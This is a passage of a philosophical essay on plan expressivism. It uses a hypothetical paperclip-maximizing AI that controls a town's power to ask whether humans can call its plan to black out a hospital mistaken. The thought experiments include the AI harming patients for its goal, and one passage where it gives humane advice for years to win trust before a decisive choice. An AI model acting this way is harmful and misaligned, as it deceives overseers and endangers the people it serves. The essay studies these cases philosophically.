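
Ayer denied all three. Railton argues that expressivists needn't follow him. The engineer can claim the first two, since she calls the AI's judgment false and thinks it would be false whoever approved of it. The third is more doubtful. She and her neighbours can test their view of blackouts by examining what past ones did to people, comparing cases and listening to each other. But these methods work on planners who already give the town some weight, and she may have no test that the AI would accept.

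Gibbard accepts the three marks, but he says that expressivism by itself doesn't entail them. He comes to accept them when he plans, which is the kind of thinking the theory describes. So plan expressivism allows the engineer to treat her dispute with the AI as objective, but it doesn't require her to. Another coherent planner could treat every clash of final aims as a matter of taste, like whether to eat asparagus.

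Objectivity also seems to require that Hera herself could be wrong, and Schroeter and Schroeter think Gibbard can't allow for this. They grant that she can find fault with Zeus. But they argue that on Gibbard's theory, her word "right" most naturally refers to whatever she now plans to do, and in that case her present judgments can't be false.

Railton's discussion of Stevenson suggests a reply. A man might decide that "valuable" means "conducive to the greatest happiness", then learn that the happiest society would be like the one in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and begin to doubt whether happiness is so valuable if it requires such a society. Stevenson's comment was "So much the worse for the definition." The man can doubt his criterion because he uses "valuable" to settle what to go for, and he can reopen that question whenever he learns more. The engineer can do the same. For Railton,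 taking a subject to be objective involves being ready to find that one's criteria were inadequate.

Gibbard accepts the point within limits. He regards himself as highly fallible, yet he is certain that he mustn't torture someone for amusement. He can keep "wrong" distinct in meaning from any natural description without doubting every moral claim he accepts. Likewise, the engineer is entitled to use the word "mistaken" without pretending to have doubts about the hospital.

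The Schroeters have a second objection, which this reply doesn't answer. Andy's only aim is to clasp hands as much as possible, Greta's is to count blades of grass, and each calls an act "zing" to express a plan to do it. The Schroeters think a fair interpreter would take Andy's word to pick out hand-clasping and Greta's to pick out grass-counting. So although their plans conflict, there is nothing they disagree about. A realist has to explain, from a standpoint that favours neither, why both are talking about the same property. Gibbard leaves it to moral theory to find the property, as we leave it to chemists to find out what water is. The Schroeters reply that this still leaves unexplained why both speakers' words pick out whatever the moral theorist finds.

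This seems to be a good reason to deny that Gibbard has secured everything a realist wants. Applied to the AI, it means that no neutral observer could show from the meaning of "ought" that the engineer is right. But she is answering the question of what to do if one is the AI, not claiming to speak as a neutral observer, and her answer is incompatible with the AI's whether or not anyone neutral can judge between them. Those who think "mistaken" means "a neutral observer could show that you are wrong" will find her use of the word empty. By that definition, though, the egoist and his opponent couldn't call each other mistaken either, and few people would stop using the word in that case.

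### Doing without minimal truth

Tristram McPherson (2022), in *Expressivism without Minimalism*, thinks that expressivists would do better not to rely on minimal truth. He adapts an example of Elizabeth Anscombe's to explain how they see moral judgment. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he puts in his trolley. If both lists say "butter" and the trolley has none, the shopper should fetch some, but the detective should correct her list. Beliefs are like the detective's list, but according to expressivists, judgments about what one ought to do are like the shopper's.

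Minimal truth appeals to expressivists for two reasons. People can reply "That's true" to "I ought to resist racism" but not to "Hooray for bears!", and minimal truth explains the difference by the form of the sentences. It also means expressivists don't have to say there is no truth about whether child abuse is wrong. But McPherson thinks it has serious drawbacks. Minimal truth is itself controversial, partly because sentences such as "This sentence is not true" cause problems for the pattern it relies on. An expressivist who adopts it, and then extends it to words like "fact" and "property", may end up saying everything a realist says, which makes it hard to state what they disagree about.

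McPherson also doubts that minimal truth captures what people mean. Suppose we introduce a stronger word, "accurate", for sentences that describe things, as the detective's list does, and get them right. If expressivism is correct, no sentence about what one ought to do is accurate. Yet McPherson guesses that many ordinary speakers would call their moral claims accurate and say that this is what they had meant by "true". If so, many of the townspeople who call the AI's judgment false are accusing it of misdescribing something. If they used "false" only in the minimal sense, they could still call the judgment false, but they would not be making that accusation.

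He suggests that expressivists should instead say that people overextend the word "true", which is a natural and mostly harmless mistake. We learn the word from sentences that describe things, and we also use those sentences in arguments. Moral sentences have the same grammar, and we have to use them in arguments if we are to plan together, so we call them "true" as well.

An engineer who stopped calling the AI's judgment false, or did so only loosely, would lose very little. She would still judge that the AI ought to leave the power on, reject its judgment, and draw conclusions about what she and her colleagues should do. Their disagreement consists in their incompatible plans, so it doesn't depend on minimal truth. She would also gain nothing by insisting on accuracy, since her own judgment isn't accurate in that sense either.

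Gibbard isn't persuaded that he should stop calling moral judgments true and false. He says his view is distinctive because it doesn't explain moral thinking in terms of representation, and he can keep that feature while using those words. His position fits the way people talk better than McPherson's does. Some of the engineer's neighbours may also want the AI to have got the world wrong, and neither position supports that claim.

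### Is the AI's mistake an innocent one?

We might agree that the AI is mistaken and still feel that it could hardly have done better. Daskal calls an act an innocent mistake when we endorse it in one way and condemn it in another, and he distinguishes three kinds of innocent mistake.

The first kind of mistake comes from missing information. Suppose a faulty sensor reports that the hospital is empty, and a well-meaning AI cuts the building's power to stop a fire. We would plan to cut the power on that evidence, but to leave it on if we knew about the patients. Plan expressivists can easily describe this case as a pair of plans for two states of information. The paperclip AI knows about the patients, so its mistake isn't of this kind.

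Gibbard believes there is a second kind of case, in which an agent has all the facts and plans as he should, but the plan is still wrong. He imagines Greeks who think that people should develop their capacities to the full, and that Scythians would do this best by being warlike. The Greeks also think that people should think for themselves. But Scythians who think for themselves conclude that pleasure is what matters and that peace brings more of it. So the Greeks judge that the thing to *do*, if one is a Scythian, is to be a soldier, but that the thing to *plan* to do is to live in peace.

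Daskal argues that the Greeks' position is inconsistent. They recommend independent thinking because it develops people's capacities. If it leads Scythians away from the life that would develop theirs, the Greeks should either stop recommending it to Scythians or change their minds about what develops a Scythian's capacities. More generally, he thinks any reason to trust an adviser about what to plan is equally a reason to trust that adviser about what to do. These reasons could differ if merely having a plan brought some reward, as in Gregory Kavka's puzzle about a prize for *intending* to drink a mild poison, but the Scythians get no such reward.

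Kurth defends Gibbard with an everyday example, in which I am confident that the thing to do, if I am you, is to spend the holiday in the mountains. I can set that confidence aside and ask what I should do if I came to doubt my ability to judge for you. Perhaps I should then trust a calmer, better-informed version of you, who would choose the seaside. My confident answer still overrides that one, so I can say that your plan to go to the seaside was well formed but mistaken.

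This removes the contradiction, because the second answer holds only on the supposition that I have lost confidence. Whether it makes the AI's mistake innocent depends on whom the engineer would trust if she lost confidence. The AI already knows the facts and doesn't get angry, so a better-informed and calmer version of it would be no different. She knows it would advise blacking out the town. If she doubted her ability to plan for being the AI, she might ask a nurse rather than that version of the AI. In that case she has no plan to plan as the AI does, and its mistake isn't innocent in Gibbard's sense.

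Daskal's third kind of mistake is an innocent mistake of mental constitution, in which the agent's make-up prevents him from seeing what is wrong with his act. His example is the psychopath Mortis, whom the AI closely resembles. Daskal thinks such mistakes are real and that Gibbard can't describe them. Suppose a townsman has accepted Daskal's advice to plan by the aims of whoever is acting. He plans to cut the power if he is the AI, and to feel no guilt about it, but he still thinks the blackout is somehow wrong. An admirer of the AI sees nothing wrong with it. Daskal points out that the two may have exactly the same plans, for feelings as well as actions. If moral judgments are plans, the two don't disagree, but Daskal thinks they obviously do.

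Kurth replies that we can assess planners as well as plans. For Gibbard, someone's trustworthiness as a judge depends partly on having a normal mental constitution, and we may refuse to give any weight to a judge whose conclusions we find monstrous. So the townsman can concede that the thing to do, if one is the AI, is to cut the power, and add that the AI is mistaken because its constitution is deviant. Kurth accepts a restriction he finds in Gibbard's work, that the townspeople may say this among themselves but would be browbeating the AI if they said it to the AI.

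This is hard to apply to an AI because "normal" here means statistically normal. Kurth notes in passing that it is unclear what to say if the Caligulas came to outnumber everyone else. Software can be copied quickly, and if someone made a million copies of the AI, its constitution would be the common one and the townspeople's would be deviant. We could fix "normal" to mean normal among humans as they are now, but then we would be relying on our confidence in human judgment instead of on statistics.

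Distrusting a judge also isn't the same as rejecting his verdict, since an untrustworthy judge can still be right. Someone who really plans to cut the power if he is the AI accepts its judgment that it ought to, and by minimal truth he has to call that judgment true. He can say that the AI is a terrible guide to life in general, but not that it is mistaken about this. Daskal seems right that a planner who concedes this much cannot, within the theory, call the AI mistaken.

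The engineer avoids this difficulty because she doesn't make the concession. She plans to leave the power on even for the case in which she is the AI, so she can call its judgment false without first deciding what kind of mind it has. She can also grant that it reasoned flawlessly from its aim and would not have found its error however long it thought. She would then be treating the AI as innocent in a sense, without endorsing any part of its plan.

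### Mistaken, irrational, blameworthy, dangerous

People who talk about hostile machines tend to run several complaints together. They come apart when we ask what each one alleges.

| Complaint | What it alleges | Does it hold of the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | Its judgment about what to do is one to reject | Yes, according to anyone who plans against cutting the power |
| Irrational, in the sense of incoherent | Its beliefs, plans and preferences don't fit together | No |
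| Blameworthy | It merits resentment, and guilt if it could feel any | Depends on whether its make-up excuses it |
| Dangerous | It is likely to do serious harm | Yes, as long as it controls the power |

Whether the AI is dangerous is mostly a matter of prediction, and the AI can agree that it is a danger to the town. Disconnecting it from the grid would make it harmless but no less mistaken. The egoist thinks it is dangerous but not mistaken.

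"Irrational" is an awkward word here because Gibbard uses "rational" to mean more than coherent. Railton describes him baffling economists at conferences by insisting that some ends aren't worth wanting even if one could pursue them with perfect consistency. The engineer may call the AI irrational in that broader sense, but she would only be repeating that its aim is one to reject. The word could also mislead her colleagues into looking for a malfunction.

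Whether humans can coherently blame the AI is harder to settle. In his chapter on moral concepts, Stephen Darwall argues that one can't coherently blame someone while accepting that he had sufficient reason for what he did. This rules out blame from the egoist and anyone else who plans by the AI's aim, but not from the engineer, who denies that the AI had sufficient reason. Even so, the AI may have an excuse. Gibbard imagines a parent who can save a whole group of people only by sacrificing her own daughter, and who saves her daughter. He is inclined to think that she should have felt obligated to save the group but shouldn't feel guilty afterwards, because nobody can demand so much of a person.

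The AI's excuse would be different from the parent's. The parent feels moved to save the other lives but can't bring herself to do it, while the AI feels no such concern and could easily leave the switches alone. Some people will think this makes the AI's case worse, and others will think it makes no more sense to resent something that can't care about the town than to resent a flood. Plan expressivism doesn't settle which view is right, because judging that the AI has an excuse is itself planning not to resent it. The engineer could reject all of the AI's values and still plan not to resent it.

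## Since the AI can say the same of us, may humans stand by their verdict?

The AI can reason just as the engineer does and reach the opposite conclusion. It plans to cut the power, so it rejects her judgment and, by minimal truth, can call it false. It can add that she would be mistaken even if every human agreed with her, since its plan doesn't depend on what humans approve of.

This doesn't make both of them right. If someone asks the engineer whether the AI is right to call her mistaken, she will say no, because saying yes would mean accepting its plan. But she may lose some confidence when she notices that the AI would say the same about her, and several arguments in metaethics suggest she should.

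### Can the engineer suspect that she is the one who is wrong?

Most people think that they could be wrong about morality in the same way as anyone else. Andy Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, argued that quasi-realists can't make sense of this. His reasoning, which Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, sets out, goes roughly as follows:

1. To call another person's moral view mistaken is to reject it. A quasi-realist can explain this easily, and she can explain rejecting her own past views in the same way.
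2. She needs a different explanation of "I might be mistaken now", because she doesn't reject the views she holds now. Blackburn's explanation is that she suspects some improvement in her outlook, such as more information or more sympathy, would lead her to give the view up.
3. Some views are stable, which means that their holder would keep them through every change she would count as an improvement. When two people hold opposed views and both views are stable, their disagreement is fundamental.
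4. If one of her own views is stable, no such improvement would lead her to give it up. So there is nothing left for the thought that it might be mistaken to mean.
5. She can still reject someone else's stable view, and so call it mistaken.
6. Quasi-realism therefore guarantees that none of her own views is both stable and mistaken, but it guarantees nothing of the kind about other people's.

Blackburn himself had said that it would be "unpardonably smug" to think oneself immune from error in a way that others are not.

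The dispute over the blackout looks fundamental. The AI knows the facts and its plans are coherent, so no change it would count as an improvement would alter its view. Suppose the engineer's view is just as stable. She can't be sure of this, and Lenman notes that such uncertainty helps keep people humble in practice. But if Egan is right, each can suspect only the other of a fundamental mistake.

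She has a reason to distrust this guarantee, because she thinks the AI's view is stable but mistaken. If the AI argued that its view must be correct because it would survive every change the AI would welcome, she would call that a bad argument, so she can hardly accept the same argument for her own view.

In his reply to Egan, Blackburn explains what is wrong with the argument. Egan's guarantee depends on the claim that a view is true if nothing its holder would *recognize* as an improvement would undermine it. Blackburn accepts only that a view is true if no improvement would undermine it, whether or not the holder would recognize it as one. A slaveholder might think that listening to slaves can only cloud a person's judgment. His view of slavery might survive every change he would welcome, even though learning to listen would have been an improvement. The engineer can wonder whether she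 is like him in some way she can't see.

Lenman doubts that this removes the worry entirely. In a fundamental disagreement, everyone whose moral outlook the engineer admires, or could come to admire, agrees with her, and Lenman finds it hard to say what the thought that she is wrong would then mean. Sinclair and Chamberlain (2022) are more sympathetic to Blackburn in *The Evolutionary Debunking of Quasi-Realism*. They think quasi-realists have to explain how people use the idea of moral error, but don't have to say what moral error consists in, because which views are in error is itself a moral question. Michael Ridge's *I Might be Fundamentally Mistaken* points out that Egan took Blackburn's account of self-doubt to be the only one open to quasi-realists.

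Blackburn's distinction seems to allow the engineer as much self-doubt as she needs. She can suspect that one of her standards for improvement is bad, as the slaveholder's was, without being able to say which. Such a general doubt gives her no particular reason to change her mind about the hospital.

Lenman answers that smugness is a vice in conversation, and that a good person avoids both smugness and its opposite, a craven lack of confidence in one's convictions. People who have to live together need to talk about their differences, and nobody should demand more humility from the other side than she brings herself. An expressivist can meet this standard of reciprocity as well as anyone else. Lenman admits to being fairly smug in his belief that rape and torture are wrong, and doesn't think this is a fault.

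He then imagines the Others, clever beings in a remote galaxy whose moral beliefs are alien and perhaps horrible. He sees no point in calling them wrong. He thinks they are just very different, and that we might find what they do horrible in the way that earthquakes are horrible.

If the engineer took this attitude to the AI, she would stop calling it mistaken and treat it only as a hazard. But the Others are far away, while the AI controls the town's power. The engineer and her colleagues have to decide what to do about it, and one of them may begin to think it has a point. Telling him that the AI is mistaken is clearly useful, even if telling the AI is not. Lenman himself allows that, because other people are listening, people sometimes argue with an opponent they can't persuade.

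### Does she owe the AI a compromise?

In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), David Enoch argues that clashes of preference call for an even-handedness that moral disputes don't. Suppose two friends are planning an afternoon together, and one wants to see a film while the other wants to play tennis. Neither should insist on her own choice just because it is hers. They should toss a coin or take turns. But if they have to defuse a bomb and disagree about which wire to cut, the one who has good reason to be confident may insist. Enoch thinks moral disputes are like the second case. If one friend's idea of fun would hurt a dog, the other doesn't have to agree to take turns.

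Enoch concludes that moral judgments can't just be preferences, since we would then owe each other compromises that we plainly don't owe. This seems to be a problem for plan expressivism, because Gibbard explains judgments about what is okay in terms of ruling out preferences. If the AI prefers a dark town and the engineer prefers a lit one, perhaps they should compromise on a blackout for half the night and 500 paperclips.

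Whether the engineer's plan counts as a preference here depends on why the friends should toss a coin. The first friend wants to see the film because she would enjoy it, and if she enjoyed tennis more, she would plan to play tennis. She can also see that her friend's enjoyment matters as much as her own. The engineer's plan, like Gibbard's plan about torture, doesn't depend on her tastes, so treating people's tastes equally doesn't require her to give way.

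A planner also could not coherently compromise in every clash of plans. On Gibbard's theory, the judgment that we ought to compromise is itself a plan, because it is a judgment about what to do. Someone who compromised over every plan would therefore have to compromise over this one with people who reject it.

Enoch could reply that the AI's plan doesn't depend on tastes either, since the AI plans to make paperclips even for the case of being someone who hates them. If this independence from tastes excused a planner from compromise, it would also excuse a fanatic who thinks every house should be green whatever anyone, including himself, likes.

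The engineer should accept that this feature of her plan doesn't justify her in standing firm. The harm that a blackout would do to the patients justifies her. A house of the wrong colour does little harm, so she thinks the fanatic ought to give way. He will disagree, and she will think he is mistaken about that too.

This is a moral defence of standing firm, whereas Enoch wants an explanation of why moral disputes in general differ from clashes of preference. But the stakes seem to affect whether compromise is reasonable in factual disputes too. Two friends who disagree about an answer in a pub quiz can reasonably take turns choosing which answer to give, even though one of them has the facts wrong. If they disagree about how to defuse a bomb, taking turns is much less reasonable, because a mistake would kill them both. So a willingness to compromise isn't a reliable sign that people regard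 a dispute as a clash of preferences.

The engineer may still have to make a deal. If the AI could black out the town for a week, letting it have an hour a night might be the safest course. She could bargain with it because it is dangerous, without thinking that its aim has an equal claim.

### Evolution shaped our plans and training shaped the AI's

Suppose the AI wants paperclips only because its training rewarded factory output. The engineer may feel that this discredits its plans, since nobody designed the training to find out what is worth wanting. But the AI can reply that she cares about children and neighbours because her ancestors left more descendants by doing so, and that nobody designed evolution to find that out either.

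Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) gives evidence for the AI's claim about humans. People in very different cultures think that we have greater obligations to our own children than to strangers, and that we should treat people well if they have treated us well. We can imagine creatures who think the opposite, and who see an act's danger to themselves as a reason to do it, but they would run off cliffs, attack their young and soon die out. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull towards helping others who have groomed them or shared food with them. Street thinks we inherit tendencies to feel that something is called for, which are more basic than ready-made moral judgments, and that culture and reflection then develop these tendencies.

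Street's dilemma is for realists, who believe in truths about value that don't depend on our attitudes. They have to say how those truths are related to the evolutionary forces that shaped us. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led us to the truth, and most of our value judgments are probably mistaken. If realists say that natural selection favoured ancestors who could grasp these truths, they are making a scientific claim, and Street thinks it is a bad one. Caring for one's children spreads one's genes whether or not there are any truths about value, so we don't need such truths to explain why people do it.

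In *Mind-Independence Without the Mystery* (2011), Street used this argument against quasi-realists. The engineer says that the blackout would be wrong whatever anyone thought of it. Street argues that if expressivism entitles the engineer to say this, she faces the same dilemma as a realist.

In "How Much Realism?" (2011), as Lenman describes it, Gibbard replies by distinguishing two kinds of realism that a quasi-realist might imitate. Vast realism treats our judgments as indicators of facts separate from us, much as a thermometer's reading indicates the temperature. We then have to ask whether our judgments are reliable indicators, and Street's dilemma shows that we have no good answer. Tempered realism has standards for when to trust a judgment about what to do, but it doesn't treat such judgments fully as indicators of separate facts. Gibbard says that quasi-realists need to imitate only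 tempered realism, and that they can explain better than tempered realists why the thermometer model doesn't apply, since they think a judgment about what to do is a plan.

Gibbard may seem to lower the standard for knowledge exactly where moral judgments would otherwise fail to meet it. His reason is that nobody can plan coherently without trusting her own planning. Golub, in *Expressivism and the Reliability Challenge*, thinks this isn't enough. If quasi-realists say that many of our moral beliefs are true, they need to explain how we came to have true ones, and the fact that we must trust our own planning doesn't explain this.

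Golub responds by looking at what different kinds of thinking are for. Beliefs about temperature are for tracking temperature, so we expect an explanation of how they do it. According to expressivists, thinking about what to do isn't for tracking anything, so we shouldn't expect the same kind of explanation. We can say instead that evolution made us dislike pain, that pain is in fact bad, and that in this respect evolution left us well placed to judge. Sinclair and Chamberlain agree that we may use moral premises in such an explanation. They point out that nobody could explain why our empirical beliefs as a whole are reliable without assuming some empirical claims, such as that we have senses and that things in the world affect them.

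The AI can likewise say that its training made it value paperclips, that paperclips are in fact valuable, and that its training therefore left it well placed to judge. An explanation of this sort shows that the engineer can accept the facts about her origins without giving up her view, but it can't show a neutral party which side is right.

Appealing to the origins of plans doesn't favour the AI either. If we should discard every plan that comes from a process indifferent to moral truth, we should discard the AI's plans along with our own, and we would have no basis for deciding what to do about the power.

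In *Moral Lottery* (2011), Richard Chappell rejects another assumption that he thinks Street's argument needs, that we have to give every possible system of values roughly equal odds of being true. If we did, our chance of having evolved the right one would be like our chance of winning a lottery. But Chappell thinks pain is overwhelmingly more likely to be bad in itself than good in itself, and no random draw settled which it is. The AI will give better odds to values that favor paperclips, but the engineer doesn't have to average her odds with the AI's unless she has some reason to trust its judgment.

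Street thinks we should escape the dilemma by giving up the idea that truths about value are independent of our attitudes, not by becoming sceptics about value. One view of this kind that she describes makes an agent's reasons depend on what it would judge in reflective equilibrium, roughly the state in which all its judgments fit together. The AI's judgments already fit together, so on this view it has reason to cut the power, and the engineer would have to take back her verdict. She may not need this escape, since Berker (2014) argues in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* that we mostly can't learn anything about the ultimate grounds of normativity from the influence of evolution.

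### What debunking would mean for the values we give an AI

These arguments also matter before anyone switches an AI on. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss their implications for the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems act on appropriate values. To explain debunking, they adapt an example from Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you are no longer justified in holding it.

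If evolution were like the pill and had affected all our values, designers couldn't even make a reasonable guess at which values to give an AI. Dale and Saad point out that telling it to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, wouldn't avoid the problem. The decision to give that instruction also rests on a value judgment, so the same argument would undermine it.

They think arguments against all our values at once are probably the least plausible, because it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to abandon so much of what we believe. Narrower arguments are harder to dismiss. Philosophers have used evolution to cast doubt on egoism, the desire for retribution and the tendency to favour our own species. An argument against favouring our own species might undermine the townspeople's belief that human interests count for more than an AI's. They would then have reason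 to reconsider how they may treat the AI, if it has interests that matter morally. But the argument wouldn't give them a reason to think that paperclips matter more than patients.

Even a bad debunking argument could do harm if an AI found it convincing. Suppose another town builds an AI that cares about the people it supplies. The AI reads about evolution, notices that its concern for them came from training, and decides that the concern is unjustified. If it then stopped caring, it would have treated the origin of its plan as settling what to do, but on Gibbard's account these are separate questions. Dale and Saad suggest that a system that lost its values in this way would probably be vulnerable to other alignment failures too.

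### Should humans defer to a better reasoner?

The AI may be much better than any human at mathematics, engineering and forecasting. We rely on experts in many other matters, so perhaps the engineer should trust its conclusion about the power too.

Gibbard explains this kind of trust in his Berkeley lectures. He calls the confident judgments on which planning ultimately rests *de facto* intuitions. Whether a person has one is a psychological question. A de facto intuition is also an intuition *de jure* if we ought to rely on it, and to think that we ought to rely on it is to plan to do so.

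Psychology, or its counterpart for machines, can establish that the engineer has an intuition about the patients' suffering and that the AI has one about paperclips, and it can explain where both came from. It can't settle which intuition she is to rely on, because that is a question about what to do.

Gibbard says that a person has to rely on some of her own intuitions. At any one moment, she can count suffering as a reason without thinking about her intuitions, so her reason is the suffering and not the fact that she finds its badness obvious. But nobody can keep working everything out from scratch, so to plan over time she has to place some trust in what she found obvious before. She doesn't have to trust the AI's intuitions to plan, so she can favour her own without claiming any special insight.

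She might still ask what she would think in better conditions. Gibbard suggests that ideal conditions for judgment might include having full information, taking it in vividly, and being alert, engaged and dispassionate. In his example, two canoes have capsized, and a father on the river bank can save either his own daughter, who is further away, or two children he doesn't know. Suppose Gibbard learns that in ideal conditions he would judge that the father ought to save his daughter. This psychological finding doesn't entail that the father ought to save her. Gibbard reaches that conclusion only because, in calling the conditions ideal, he has planned to trust the judgments he would make in them, which for him means being disposed to emulate them in his own judgments.

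The AI, which is calm and well informed, meets most of these conditions. If the engineer planned to trust any judgment a planner makes in such conditions, she would have to accept the blackout. She can conclude instead that the conditions aren't enough on their own. They suit a human being who already cares about other people but may be too upset or distracted to think clearly. Calm and knowledge will help such a person see what matters, but they won't make a planner care about patients if it doesn't already.

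Skill in mathematics doesn't show that the AI is a good judge of what matters, either. Gibbard (2009), in *Evolving Moral Knowledge*, points out that we use arithmetic in collecting and counting pebbles. If the AI says that two baskets hold 91 pebbles between them, anyone can tip them out and count. We can also check its forecasts, by waiting to see whether the power fails when the AI said it would. A good record gives the engineer an excellent reason to plan to rely on its sums and forecasts. But counting pebbles can't show how much a patient's life matters compared with 1,000 paperclips. Even if the AI's forecasts of what a blackout would do to the hospital are perfect, the engineer can accept them all and still plan to leave the power on.

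The AI's disagreement alone shouldn't worry her much either. Once she knows that it cares only about paperclips, she can predict that it will favour the blackout whether or not a blackout is a good idea, so she learns nothing new when it says so. But if a second AI, which had always given great weight to the town's welfare, also recommended cutting the power, that would surprise her, and she should want to know what it had noticed.

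Even the first AI can say things that should make her reconsider. It might tell her that a transformer is about to explode, and that a short blackout tonight would save the hospital. Its motive for telling her doesn't matter if she can check the transformer. It could also point out a conflict among her own judgments.

Gibbard takes an example of such a conflict from Richard Zeckhauser. You have to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, but you may pay to have one bullet removed. Most people would pay less to remove one bullet out of four than to remove the only bullet. Orthodox decision theory implies that they should pay more. The four-bullet game gives the same chances as a game with two rounds. The first round has three bullets, and you can't pay to remove any. If you survive, the second round has two bullets, and you may pay to remove both. In either game, your overall chance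 of survival is one in three if you don't pay and one in two if you do. So removing one bullet out of four should be worth as much as removing both bullets in the second round, which is surely worth more than removing a lone bullet.

Gibbard accepts this conclusion, though he says experts still dispute it. Whatever people decide, they have to give up at least one intuition they found compelling. If the AI found a similar conflict in the engineer's plans for the hospital's backup generators, she should reconsider them, however alien its aims. She could check each step herself, relying on her own judgments, so she would be learning from the AI without adopting its plans.

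An AI could also earn some trust about what matters, though not by being good at arithmetic. Suppose it had disagreed with someone ten times about how to treat patients, and each time, after thinking hard and talking to other people, she had come to agree with it. She would then have a reason to take it seriously the eleventh time, even before she could follow its argument. She would be judging its record by her own standards, since she has no others, but what it said would already have changed those standards.

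The AI at the power station has no such record, and it would have a motive to build one. If it expected one very large decision about the power supply in ten years, it might give the town wise and humane advice until then so that people would trust it when the decision came. The engineer therefore needs to know what the AI wants as well as how often it has been right.

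## Which arguments from facts, consistency and its own aims could change the AI's plans?

The engineer might also try to change the AI's mind. Telling it that the patients will suffer won't help, because it already knows this and gives their suffering no weight. She has to start from something it accepts, such as a fact about the factory, a conflict among its own plans, or its wish for more paperclips.

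### A fact that reverses the decision

The AI has its facts right, but suppose it had missed one. The factory gets its wire from a steelworks in the town. If the furnace there loses power for a night, the metal inside sets solid, and the factory gets no wire for six weeks. The AI would gain 1,000 paperclips tonight by cutting the power, but lose 40,000 later. When the engineer shows it the furnace's specifications, the AI leaves the power on.

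She has reversed the AI's decision without changing its final aim. It still plans to do whatever yields the most paperclips, so if the steelworks buys a generator, the AI will go back to planning a blackout.

Bernard Williams has a similar example in *Internal and external reasons* (1979). A man wants a gin and tonic and doesn't know that the bottle in front of him contains petrol. Williams says the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, though he thinks he does. His desire to drink what is in the bottle depends on a false belief, so he loses it when he learns the truth, but he still wants gin. In the same way, the AI would drop its plan to cut the power tonight if it learned that the plan depended on a false belief, but it would still want paperclips.

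Facts can undo any aim that an agent has only as a means to something else. Suppose another AI makes paperclips because it believes that the town's offices are short of them. If the engineer shows it a warehouse full of unsold paperclips, it will stop. The two AIs may behave alike until somebody presents such a fact, so presenting one is worth trying even with a machine that seems to care only about paperclips.

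### Paying to remove a bullet

A planner with no false beliefs may still have plans that clash. In Zeckhauser's game of Russian roulette, for example, most people would pay less to remove one of four bullets than to remove the only bullet. The argument that they should pay more to remove one of the four assumes that the player cares only about surviving and how much money she will have if she does. *Zeckhauser's roulette*, an online discussion of the case, makes this explicit by supposing that she has no heirs and that her money disappears when she dies.

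Death has value 0 here, and *u*(*x*) is the value to her of being alive after paying *x*. The most she should pay is the price at which paying is exactly as good as not paying. For removing one bullet out of four, that is the price *x* at which 3/6 × *u*(*x*) = 2/6 × *u*(0).

| What she can buy | Chance of survival if she doesn't pay | Chance if she pays | Highest price she should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
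| Removal of the only bullet | 5/6 | 1 | *x* such that *u*(*x*) = 5/6 × *u*(0) |
| Removal of one bullet out of four | 2/6 | 3/6 | *x* such that *u*(*x*) = 2/3 × *u*(0) |
| Removal of both bullets out of two | 4/6 | 1 | *x* such that *u*(*x*) = 2/3 × *u*(0) |

Removing the only bullet and removing one of four each add one sixth to her chance of survival. But the first multiplies that chance by 1.2 and the second by 1.5. Since she will have the money only if she lives, the second is worth more of it to her.

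Gibbard reaches the same result without a formula by comparing the game with a two-round version that has three bullets in the first round and two in the second. The comparison assumes, as Gibbard believes, that it doesn't matter whether the game has one round or two, or whether she settles her price before or after the first round.

A planner who would give up less can lose out by her own standards. Suppose engineers make a paperclip-loving AI play the game with a die. If a bad number comes up, they disconnect the AI for good. If it survives, it will make 600,000 paperclips, and it can give up some of these to have bad numbers removed. It would give up 100,000 to remove a single bad number and 200,000 to remove both of two, but only 50,000 to remove one of four. The engineers offer it the two-round version, with three bad numbers in the first round and two in the second, and they will remove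 those two in exchange for 150,000 paperclips.

Before the first round, the AI sees the offer as giving up 150,000 paperclips to remove one bad number out of four, which is too much. It gives up 1,000 paperclips to have the engineers withdraw the offer. Then it survives the first round, faces two bad numbers, and decides that the offer is worth 150,000 after all. It gives up another 1,000 to get the offer back, and accepts it. It now has the same chance of survival as if it had planned to accept from the start, but 2,000 fewer paperclips.

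Even a planner who cares only about paperclips has a reason to avoid this, though it may be able to do so without changing its prices. Edward McClennen, a critic of orthodox decision theory whom Gibbard cites, argues that a planner can avoid such losses by sticking to its original plan. *Zeckhauser's roulette* defends the usual human response by appealing to regret. If someone who faces two bullets won't pay enough to remove them and is killed, she dies because she was stingy, whereas someone who faces four has to risk death whatever she pays. This may excuse a person who minds dying of stinginess, but it doesn't help an AI that cares only about paperclips.

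An AI that already fitted decision theory would give up 100,000 paperclips to remove a single bad number, and 200,000 in each of the other two cases. The argument gives such an AI no reason to change its plans, because they already fit the theory. The AI at the power station fits decision theory by stipulation.

Decision theory constrains the form of an aim, not its content. Gibbard explains that a planner whose choices meet certain conditions acts as if she assigned each possible outcome a probability and a value, then chose the option with the highest expected value. The conditions require only some scale of value, which could be the number of paperclips, the number of patients who live or the number who die.

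Arguments from consistency can change an AI's plans more when it has several aims. Gibbard mentions experiments in which people given a coffee mug wouldn't swap it for a chocolate bar, while people given the bar wouldn't swap it for the mug. Similarly, an AI that cared about both patients and paperclips might refuse to take the hospital's power to make 1,000 paperclips, but also refuse to restore that power if doing so meant giving up 1,000 paperclips it was already counting on. The engineer could point out that it was weighing the same things both times. The AI would then have to decide how much each mattered, though it could decide either way. If paperclips were its only aim, correcting its inconsistencies might just make it better at getting them.

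### How far could the AI's own deliberation take it?

Williams gives a general account of the limits of such arguments. When we say that someone has a reason to do something, we may mean that doing it would serve one of his motives. Williams calls this an internal reason. An external reason would be one that a person had regardless of his motives, and Williams thinks there are none. He holds, roughly, that a person has a reason to do something only if he could come to want to do it by deliberating soundly from what he already cares about.

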